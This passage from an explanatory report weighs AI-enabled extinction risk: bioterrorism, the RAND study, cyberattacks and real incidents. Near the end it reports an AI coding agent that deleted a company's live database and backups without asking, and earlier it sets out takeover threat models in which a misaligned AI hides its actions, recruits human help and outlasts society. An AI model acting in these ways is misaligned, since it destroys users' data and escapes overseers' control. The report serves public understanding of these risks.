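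Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar division in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls biology by far the most worrying area of misuse and expects casualties "potentially in the millions or more" from a major attack. He discusses existential danger mostly in connection with AI systems that act on their own. His one biological example on that scale is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known living things.

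Smith, Hendrycks and Amodei use different labels but rely on the same three claims: pathogens copy themselves, attacks may advance faster than defences, and AI may give the necessary skills to people who already have the motive.

A contagious disease differs from other weapons because it copies itself. The damage from a bomb or a poison depends on how much of it the attacker can make, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang observe that a small release of a pathogen can grow into a worldwide disaster. One person could therefore harm billions. However, natural diseases copy themselves too, and humanity has survived all of them. Epidemics also tend to slow down as people fall ill, stay at home or become immune.

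The claim about defence is mainly about time. Hendrycks and colleagues cite COVID-19's omicron variant, which infected one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within about 100 days of its discovery. Smith grants that AI might design a vaccine within hours, but people would still have to manufacture it, distribute it and persuade others to take it, which took months with the COVID vaccines. Amodei agrees that an infection spreads by itself, while the response has to be organized across huge numbers of people.

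This reasoning applies best to defences that nobody can prepare before the attack. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and routine monitoring for new diseases don't depend on knowing which pathogen is coming, so governments can put them in place beforehand. Amodei recommends all of these, although he expects only limited help from them. How badly defence would lag therefore depends partly on which of these measures governments adopt before an attack.

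The claim about skill and motive is mostly Amodei's. Mass murder takes both the ability and the wish to commit it, and he thinks the two rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character and a promising career to lose, while the people who most want to kill strangers usually lack the patience and training. An AI system that could coach an ordinary person through the whole process would give a "disturbed loner", such as Smith's teenager, the abilities of a trained virologist.

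Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard anyone raise, is that people who could use AI to carry out a biological attack may not want to. Such an attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at a particular enemy, lacks the military drama that many violent people seem to crave, and would take months of steady work. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He still considers lack of motive poor protection, because ideological terrorists are often patient, and only one person among millions needs to develop the motive over several years.

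That answer is convincing for attacks in general, but an attack that threatens the species requires a much rarer motive, because most terrorists want something for a community they expect to survive. One exception was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world.

### Could anyone design such a disease?

Biologists more often dispute an earlier step, the design of the virus. Claus Wilke has designed viruses on computers and develops AI systems for protein design. In a reply to Smith, which Belshaw quotes at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Wilke accepts that somebody may one day use an AI-designed agent to do some harm, perhaps killing hundreds or a few thousand people. But he is quite confident that an attack killing millions is at least a few decades away.

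There is a tradeoff between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads. Seasonal flu spreads easily but is usually mild, while avian flu is far more dangerous but has so far spread poorly between people. Wilke sees no reason to think that AI could combine the worst features of both, because nobody has done the basic science this would require, and a model cannot work out the answer without long and expensive experiments. He also argues that the virus that kills the most people overall would be only moderately lethal, since people take precautions against a disease that obviously kills. He thinks COVID was close to that level of lethality, and doubts that a designed virus could do more damage.

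Smith responds to arguments from nature by arguing that nature has already produced something close to his scenario, since Old World diseases killed perhaps 90% of the population of the Americas after European contact. He also argues that the absence of natural examples proves little, because evolution does not favor viruses that destroy civilization, just as it did not favor wheels. He cites Stanford researchers who used an AI model to design viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses killed their target more effectively than the natural virus used as the template.

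Neither Wilke's nor Smith's evidence fully supports his conclusion. Wilke's ceiling looks too low, because the 1918 influenza killed more people than COVID in a world with less than a quarter of today's population, so a virus worse than COVID is plainly possible. The American case supports Smith's view that societies can collapse, but those deaths occurred over generations, alongside conquest and forced labour, and the peoples of the Americas survived. The bacterial viruses show that AI can improve on nature when researchers can test many designs quickly and safely, but an attacker has no comparable way to test beforehand how a new disease would behave in a human population.

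Another objection is that much of the difficulty lies in physical laboratory work, which written advice does not remove. Many biologists therefore think the threat comes from experienced researchers rather than teenagers. Trials of novices working with and without AI test this directly. In Smith's scenarios, someone else's laboratory does the work, and in the earlier of the two posts he supposes that virology will soon be largely automated. Sceptics reply that automated laboratories still struggle to do what their paying customers want, and that nobody has much commercial reason to automate the particular tasks an attacker would need. This is a reason to doubt the scenarios over the next few years, but a weaker reason to doubt them by 2035.

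### What it would take to kill everyone

The most systematic attempt to follow such scenarios all the way to extinction is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical at first. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove that hypothesis.

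The team examined how an AI system might exploit three dangers that people already regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether a system could succeed in killing every human being, not whether it would ever try. They did not count a collapse of society that left survivors.

| Scenario | What the RAND team concluded | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
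| Nuclear war | Very probably not extinction, even if all of the more than 12,000 warheads go off | Too few warheads to hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland, and less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs |
| Pathogens | A plausible extinction threat | Isolated communities, which someone would have to infect or kill by other means |
| Climate change | Not from carbon dioxide, but possible with much more powerful greenhouse gases | Producing a few hundred megatons of them without international monitors noticing |

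The team expected a nuclear war to be cataclysmic, but concluded that some people would survive and could eventually restore the human population.

Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. The team thought a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The table shows the number of survivors at several death rates, assuming a world population of 8.1 billion.

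| Share of humanity killed | People left alive |
|---|---|
| 90%, as in Smith's 2029 scenario | 810 million |
| 99%, as in the survivable war of Parfit's thought experiment | 81 million |
| 99.99%, Vermeer's example | 810,000 |
| 99.99994% | About 5,000, the line below which the 2022 forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct |

Each row has to include the people the disease never reaches. If one person in a thousand escapes infection, eight million people survive even when the disease kills everybody who catches it. Past a certain point, then, the chance of extinction depends on how many people a pathogen misses rather than on how deadly it is. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens probably could approach 100% lethality and that AI could help to spread them quickly around the world. They thought the main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves as soon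 as they understood what was happening, so somebody would have to go after those people to cause extinction.

The RAND team concluded that an AI system would need four capabilities to end humanity. Comparing these with what a lone attacker could do shows how the risk from misuse differs from the risk from misalignment.

| Capability | A lone terrorist with AI help | A misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|
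| An objective that involves extinction | Very rare, but some people have had it | Would have to come out of training, or out of a goal that leaves no room for people |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | Limited to what one person can obtain | Would need robots, hacked equipment or human helpers |
| The ability to win human help and hide its actions | Needed for months, until the release | Needed until resistance no longer matters |
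| The ability to carry on after society collapses | Almost none, since the attacker needs food and shelter and can catch the disease | Possible only if machines can supply their own power, repairs and parts |

The last row matters most. Once a disease is spreading, the terrorist who released it can do little more. He lives in the same collapsing society as everyone else and has no means of finding a remote island or a sealed base, let alone attacking one years later. A larger organization with shelters and stockpiles could continue its attacks for longer, but its protected members would be survivors too, so humanity would go extinct only if they died as well. An AI system does not have this limit. Carlsmith noted that disease might not affect it, and it could pursue the remaining communities for as long as its hardware lasted.

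Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a scenario with this structure. A powerful AI agent that someone has released hacks into humanoid robots, uses them to disperse biological weapons, and then rebuilds the infrastructure it needs over periods far longer than a human life. The pandemic cripples the human response, and the agent persists long enough to end humanity.

No existing system could do this. Smith notes that robotics is still rudimentary, so AI will need people for physical work for years to come, and a system that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. The RAND team accounted for the same dependence by having humans oversee and carry out the attack in its biological scenario, according to *How AI could put humanity at risk*, a September 2026 Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. For now, people could start such a pandemic but not carry it through to extinction,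 and AI systems could do neither alone. Both might become possible if a person who wanted everyone dead gave that goal to an AI agent able to outlast him.

Two kinds of biological or chemical harm weaken the argument that extinction needs a persistent agent, because they would reach survivors without anyone directing them. The greenhouse gases in RAND's third scenario stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and isolation would not protect people from a planet too hot to live on. Mirror life might also reach survivors this way. Amodei explains that existing organisms might be unable to digest it, so it could spread unchecked and, in the worst case, crowd out all other life on Earth. Scientists who called in 2024 for a halt to work on mirror life thought mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades, but were very uncertain about the effects. Amodei thinks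 an AI model far more capable than any in early 2026 might make them possible sooner.

Mirror life is therefore a better candidate for existential misuse than an ordinary virus, however deadly, but it is also further beyond a lone attacker's abilities.

### What the RAND study left out

Critics of the study objected that it tested only known methods. A system much more intelligent than its opponents would not be limited to nuclear war, disease and climate change, and human researchers are badly placed to guess what else it might find. In a common analogy, an amateur playing chess against the world champion cannot predict the champion's moves but can confidently predict the result. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from a career advice organization, notes that physicists first theorized nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima, so an analysis of known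 threats in 1930 would have missed the most important one.

Critics also object that taking control of humanity does not require killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after Germany's bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 Dutch inhabitants. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction slowly and by simple means, or leave people alive but powerless, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

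Defenders of the study replied that it was deliberately limited to ways of killing everyone, and that a critic who rejects three worked scenarios should supply a fourth. Both sides have a point. The chess analogy holds only if the system is as superior in the physical world as a grandmaster is on the board, where there are no supply lines and pieces move instantly. Rotterdam fell to a state with an army at the border, and the occupation ended after five years. But the study cannot support the conclusion that AI is unlikely to end humanity's control of its future, because it did not examine that question.

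These objections also support concern about misaligned AI much more than concern about AI-assisted bioterrorism. A superhuman planner might develop unknown weapons or obtain a bloodless surrender. A terrorist could do so only with the help of an obedient system of that kind, and someone who commanded one could aim to rule the world instead, which is a different and probably more tempting form of misuse. If the critics are right, the gap between the two risks is wider than the study suggests.

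Vermeer still considers the danger possible. The original hypothesis failed because the team could not rule out extinction in two of its three scenarios, and he accepts that someone might build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. But he opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people value its benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He prefers measures that would help whatever the cause, such as fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance.

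### How much of the danger from AI is biological?

People who take existential risk seriously disagree widely about how much of it comes from biology. Some think nearly all the extinction risk from AI in the next few decades comes from biological weapons, because no other method has a decent chance of working. They argue that using nuclear weapons requires several humans to cooperate, that self-replicating nanomachines are at least half a century away, and that even a hostile AI system would choose the one method with a proven record of mass death.

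Others, including some who work on biological risk, consider the share small. They argue that making a pathogen much worse than anything in nature is harder than outsiders assume, that AI systems below human level help little with the hardest parts, and that a disease able to kill everyone while people resist it may be impossible. A system powerful enough to overcome those obstacles would have many other routes to power, so blocking this one would only delay it.

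Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things, so people who say "almost everything" and people who say "almost nothing" may hold quite similar beliefs about what will happen. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 possible existential catastrophes involving AI, terrorists with a pathogen cause 5, misaligned systems that use a pathogen cause 45, and misaligned systems that use other means cause 50. Pathogens are then used in 50 of the catastrophes, but biological misuse by people accounts for only 5. Perfect protection against disease would prevent between 5 and 50, depending on how many of the misaligned systems could switch to another plan.

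In the forum post *Ajeya's quick takes*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra put existential risk from AI at roughly 20 to 30% and from biology at roughly 1 to 3%, a difference of about ten times. These are personal judgements, and the biological figure probably includes some attacks in which AI plays a part, so the categories overlap here as well. The ratio still shows how far Smith's ranking is from the usual one in this community. Smith gives biological terrorism a higher chance of ending civilization than Cotra gives all biological risks of ending or permanently crippling humanity.

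*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI could raise the risk of biological extinction even if every model refuses every harmful request. It starts from the premise that nobody alive could make a disease that kills everyone, because the science does not exist yet. Without AI, humanity would probably develop that science within a hundred years. If AI speeds up research enough to do a century of biology in a decade, the dangerous knowledge arrives around 2036, and governments have ten years to prepare instead of a hundred.

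The post argues against rushing to build superintelligence to protect humanity from plagues. It concedes that a sufficiently powerful and well-aligned system could provide that protection, but only by controlling what all humans do with biology, which would amount to running the world. The danger would be greatest after AI starts to speed up research and before it can stop every attack. Shortening that period would reduce the biological risk but raise the risk of AI takeover, because it would leave less time to make sure that the system taking charge is safe.

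The post also claims that the balance between attack and defence is irrelevant, because any risk above zero is an increase from none. It is an increase, but its size matters, and the quality of the defence determines whether the new risk is one in ten or one in a million. One commenter objected that the argument assumes AI will accelerate dangerous research but not the institutions that manage it. Another suggested steering AI towards monitoring and protection, instead of treating faster or slower as the only choice.

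The sharpest disagreement was over the post's premise that no one can yet engineer a world-ending pathogen. One commenter guessed that states have been able to do so for decades and haven't because no state wants the world to end. If so, humanity already depends on the motives of those who have the ability, and the main danger from AI is that it extends that ability to groups like Aum. Safeguards on models would then address the central problem. If the post is right, such safeguards would leave most of the problem unaddressed, and the speed of scientific progress would matter more.

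Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because biologists who know how such an attack might work have good reason not to publish it. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a forum post that urges more people to work on biological risk, admits that the case for treating that risk as existential is not very compelling, and offers this secrecy as a possible explanation. That may be correct, but it leaves the public argument resting on general steps, and those make a much weaker case for extinction than for a pandemic far worse than COVID.

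### Doubts about all of these scenarios

Some experts reject arguments of this kind altogether. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the arguments "just don't really hold water". In the Los Angeles Times story, he calls them science fiction that appeals to a childish style of thinking, and says that frontier developers find them tempting because they help to recruit certain kinds of people. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who founded AMI Labs, is also dismissive and considers an AI doomsday much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

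Guerrero-Saade's point about recruitment is a reason to distrust the companies' claims. It does not show which step in the scenarios fails, and many people who believe the scenarios are not selling anything. A better reason for doubt is how few detailed scenarios exist. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey".

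People who warn about misalignment explain this vagueness with the chess analogy, and people who warn about bioterrorism explain it by the need for secrecy. Both explanations are reasonable, but they leave critics with little to check. The RAND study is valuable partly because it gives definite mechanisms and numbers that other people can challenge.

The word "doom" adds to the confusion. Axios notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Someone who denies that AI will kill everyone may therefore not be contradicting someone who expects a permanent loss of control.

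### Why cyberattacks need a separate argument

Smith considers misuse of AI in biology a threat to civilization and calls cyberattacks "a pinprick" by comparison. Most writers on catastrophic risk also rank biological misuse as the greater threat. Amodei gives two reasons for spending less time on cyberattacks: they are much less likely to kill people, especially on the scale of a biological attack, and defenders have at least some hope of keeping up. 80,000 Hours considers AI-enabled cyberwarfare unlikely to be an existential threat on its own, since even the most damaging attack on a whole society would come nowhere near causing extinction.

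These judgements reflect the fact that a cyberattack changes or destroys information, which engineers can usually restore from a copy. People die only if the information was controlling something they depend on, such as a water supply or a hospital. A computer virus copies itself as a biological one does, but it does not infect people. A fix also spreads as quickly as the virus, because a company can send a software update to millions of machines in hours, whereas health workers have to vaccinate people individually.

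One commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* used this contrast to argue against the post. Anthropic's model Mythos can find many hidden flaws in software, so it is useful for both breaking into systems and repairing them. If defenders get such a model even slightly before attackers do, they can patch the flaws it finds. Another commenter thought that defence wins in cybersecurity almost as a matter of principle, except against attacks that deceive people, and that nobody can say the same about biology.

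Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree when it comes to critical infrastructure. A web browser updates itself every few weeks, but the software that runs a power station or a waterworks may go unpatched for years or even decades. Sometimes the system can't be switched off long enough for an update, the company that wrote the program no longer exists, or other equipment works only with the old version. A flaw that AI discovers today could stay open there long after it is widely known, and an attacker needs only one such flaw. Early access may therefore help defenders much less here than it does with ordinary software.

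Physical damage also takes longer to repair than damage to data. An attack on a control system can break the machines it controls, and the same paper warns that large electrical transformers can take years to replace. Code can destroy equipment, as Stuxnet did at Iran's nuclear facilities, though at the time only highly skilled teams could carry out such an operation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that AI will give small groups that skill, and that they could also strike many targets at once. A long blackout across a large region would kill people through cold, thirst and failing hospitals, and the number of deaths would depend heavily on how soon outside help arrived.

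A cyberattack is more likely to qualify as catastrophic through financial loss. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause billions of dollars in damage. According to the Los Angeles Times story that reported his warning, such attacks might kill people and cause chaos without threatening humanity's survival, and some experts think it far-fetched that bots could overrun a network as fragmented as the internet. Losses of that size could exceed California's threshold for a catastrophe but would fall well short of the one that Saeri and colleagues use.

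80,000 Hours argues that any existential risk from cyberweapons will most likely come from another danger that a cyberattack sets off. For instance, an attack could trigger a nuclear launch or give a malicious group the information it needs to make a biological weapon.

War is the best-known version of this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI-assisted attacks to be harder to trace, which could tempt governments to carry them out and lead victims to blame the wrong country. They also think an AI-enabled cyberweapon might one day destroy a state's critical infrastructure suddenly and comprehensively. A government that believed such an attack was under way might respond before it had proof. Their own proposal for keeping the peace carries some of the same danger. They want states to deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects, with measures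 ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because of this danger, they also call for clear rules about which actions would lead to which responses.

The RAND team found that strict safeguards in command systems would currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, although this could change if militaries use AI in launch decisions. Even if those safeguards failed, some people would survive in the team's nuclear scenario. On that analysis, a cyberattack that led to nuclear war could be one of the worst events in history but would not cause human extinction.

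Stealing a frontier model's weights may matter more than a destructive cyber attack. The theft itself causes no deaths or damage, but it puts a copy of the model beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. If the biological arguments are right, the copy could help someone cause a pandemic. If the arguments about misalignment are right, the result could be worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a single person who releases a capable agent without safeguards could be enough to cause a loss of control. This is one reason they treat protecting weights as a way to prevent proliferation, like guarding nuclear material.

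Smith himself makes the best case against the word "pinprick". In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he observes that nearly all farm machinery in rich countries, from tractors to food-processing plants, runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of that software before long. A hostile AI system could then stop the machines by sending out a bad update or breaking in and wiping them. He thinks people would begin to starve within weeks and civilization would fall soon afterwards. Few humans might still know how to repair the code. Smith cites a trial by Anthropic in which developers who learned a new programming tool with AI assistance scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who worked by hand.

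Smith ranks this below bioterrorism because no single company controls AI, so people could probably use one company's model to repair what another's had broken. The collapse may also be slower than in the scenario, because the world keeps stores of grain, much of its farming uses little or no software, and machines that stop for a month at the wrong time of year ruin only one harvest. A cyberattack can kill on a huge scale only if people rely on the same software for something they cannot live without and have no other way to get it. Societies that keep spare parts, manual controls and people who understand the machines are much harder to starve.

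In Smith's other scenario in that post, the terrorist has an AI system hack into automated laboratories around the world and make the viruses there, instead of ordering them from a careless laboratory. The pandemic therefore starts with a cyberattack, which makes it harder to treat biological and cyber weapons as separate.

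## The record of real attacks and incidents

None of these scenarios has happened. In the past eighty years, terrorists have killed very few people with biological weapons, and cyberattacks have cost billions of dollars but caused few known deaths. AI agents that acted against their users' wishes have mostly deleted or exposed data.

| Kind of event | Leading example | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism with a biological weapon | Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 deaths |
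| Terrorism with a chemical weapon | Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 14 deaths |
| Cyberattack before AI agents | NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion |
| Cyberattack with AI help | Breach of nine Mexican government agencies, 2025–26 | Hundreds of millions of stolen records |
| Biological attack with AI help | None known | |
| Deployed AI agent acting against its user's wishes | Deletion of PocketOS's database, 2026 | Months of one company's data |
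| Attempted AI takeover | None known | |

### Biological attacks

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group discovered so far. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the programme using interviews with cult members, some on death row, conducted by a team led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

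The programme failed. In 1990 and 1993, members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, including near the parliament and the Imperial Palace. No one appears to have fallen ill. Several members accidentally inhaled the material and were unharmed, and one nearly drowned in a tank of it but developed no symptoms. In 1993 neighbours complained about the smell from a cult building and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack two years later.

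Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never had a strain that could cause harm. Even with one, it would probably have failed at a later step, because its members lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and rarely write down. Danzig made the same point at the launch of his team's findings, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

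The cult did kill people with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which its members released on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a later figure of 14 deaths and about 50 severe injuries, so most of the injuries were probably less serious. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where and how to release the sarin. A better plan could have killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

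Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek is more cautious, arguing that biological weapons are harder to use than many people assume, but that the cult also made many mistakes and kept trying after each failure. A more competent group might get further.

In the other well-known case, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, one of the country's leading anthrax specialists carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern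 American history. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worry more about trained people than about novices.

Neither attacker had both the skill and the desire to cause mass death. Aum wanted to kill on a huge scale but couldn't. Whoever sent the letters could handle anthrax but mailed small amounts to a few addresses, and some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin. The FBI suspected that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme. States have had the skill, money and stockpiles, but they also have to consider retaliation and the risk of infecting their own people.

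American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, Transformer reports, and almost none of these graduates attack anyone with a pathogen. People who want to kill strangers can usually get a gun or make a bomb with much less effort. Those who still choose a pathogen also have to work in secret, which makes it harder. According to Bleek, Aum avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared that police would trace the purchase. For the same reason, its scientists could hardly ask outside specialists what they were doing wrong. An AI model without safeguards might answer such questions, which is one way more people with the motive to attack could gain the skill.

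Natural diseases have killed far more people than any of these attacks. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about three million times the toll of the anthrax letters. Part of the difference comes from the choice of agent. Anthrax and botulinum toxin do not normally pass from person to person, so every victim must be exposed to the material itself. The 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, but the victims did not infect others.

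Modern terrorism therefore offers almost no evidence about attacks with a contagious disease, and an older case adds little. In 1763 Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in North America, urged a subordinate to infect Native Americans with smallpox using blankets. About a hundred Native Americans died in the Ohio Country that year, but Transformer notes that smallpox may have reached them in other ways. Pandemics show how far a contagious disease can spread, and Aum's failures show how hard it can be to produce any weapon at all, but estimates of how deadly a successful attack would be still rest on the scenarios.

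### Cyberattacks before AI agents

NotPetya is the costliest cyberattack on record. Russian military hackers released it against Ukraine in June 2017, disguised as ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It was built to destroy data, so paying didn't help. It soon spread beyond Ukraine and crippled multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, and nobody has attributed a death to the attack. Ten billion dollars is ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe, if the losses count as property damage, and a tenth of the threshold that Saeri and colleagues use.

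Attacks on hospitals have been more dangerous. WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, forced British hospitals to cancel about 19,000 appointments and cost the National Health Service an estimated £92 million. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no measurable rise in deaths. In the United States, *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that from 2016 to 2021 ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older Americans. This is a statistical estimate spread over many attacks, so no single attack comes near 50 deaths. Deaths linked to a particular attack are rare. In 2025 a London hospital trust named a delayed blood test, caused by a cyberattack on its laboratory supplier, as one of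 several factors in a patient's death.

In December 2015, hackers also cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers by attacking Ukrainian power companies. Engineers restored power within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Attackers would have to break equipment, not just switch it off, to cause the kind of long regional blackout that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear.

Most of the harm from cyberattacks comes from ordinary crime. Anterola and colleagues start from a central estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, which would equal the damage from roughly one NotPetya attack every week.

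### Attacks with help from AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported that they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate 80–90% of the work. They broke into only a small number of their targets, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

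Researchers at the security company Gambit found that a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican federal and state agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* reports that the group took 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) puts the total at about 400 million records, including patient and electoral records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so many of them must appear more than once. The theft exposes them to fraud and blackmail for years, but it did not destroy anything they depend on.

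By the following summer, this way of working was no longer unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organizations; took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency |
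| Russian espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly connected with Ukraine; took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority |
| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider; reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records |
| One French-speaking activist | Copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

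Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist's case best supports this, because one person ran a campaign against political parties, media and think tanks that would once have needed a skilled team. The criminal cases are harder to interpret. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had AI tools, and Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of crime already existed, so nobody can say how much AI added to the losses. The cases closest to physical harm remained potential threats. At an energy company, for example, the criminals claimed they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

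A developer can report only the misuse it detects among its own customers. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a large sample for this subject. But no developer's figures include people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Anthropic also chose its published cases because they were notable, so they cannot show what typical misuse looks like.

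Public counts of software flaws cover the whole industry, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose researchers record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next because AI helps them look, and attackers exploit 1.4% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws would double from 700 to 1,400, even though the share stayed the same. But the total count measures discovery, so it would rise even if only defenders used AI to look, and software makers can often repair a flaw once someone has reported it.

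### Biological research that worried a developer

No one is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI help. The nearest evidence is five cases in Anthropic's September report. One involved research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and another involved research on adapting bird flu to mammals. In a third, a user had Claude draft a grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus disable immune defences. The last two involved venoms and toxins. The users were all working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

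The company was suspicious mainly because the users had got around its ban on customers in their countries, the chikungunya work was to take place at a military institute, and one of the toxin researchers had asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. Even scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

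The amount of help varied. In the bird flu case, safeguards limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged to have given largely clerical help. In the smallpox-related case, the much stronger Opus 5 wrote the whole application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. The safeguards allowed this because the proposed work would have weakened a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

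Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, goes further in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, arguing that there is now clear evidence that some people will misuse AI. He is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted each attempt. His claim about misuse is plainly true of the hackers but goes too far for the biologists, whose intentions nobody has established. The disruption was also incomplete, since the people who ran the platform in the chikungunya case regained access within days of the ban.

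Even with Claude's help, a weapons project can fail at the physical stage. The same report describes a cell in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The test launch apparently went wrong, and the cell asked Claude within hours to help explain why.

### AI agents that acted against their users' wishes

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in a test area when it ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it without asking. The backups were stored in the same place as the data and were deleted too. Some rental firms could not find records for customers who were arriving to collect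 their cars. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the disruption lasted for hours and that PocketOS could not fully recover its data from the previous few months.

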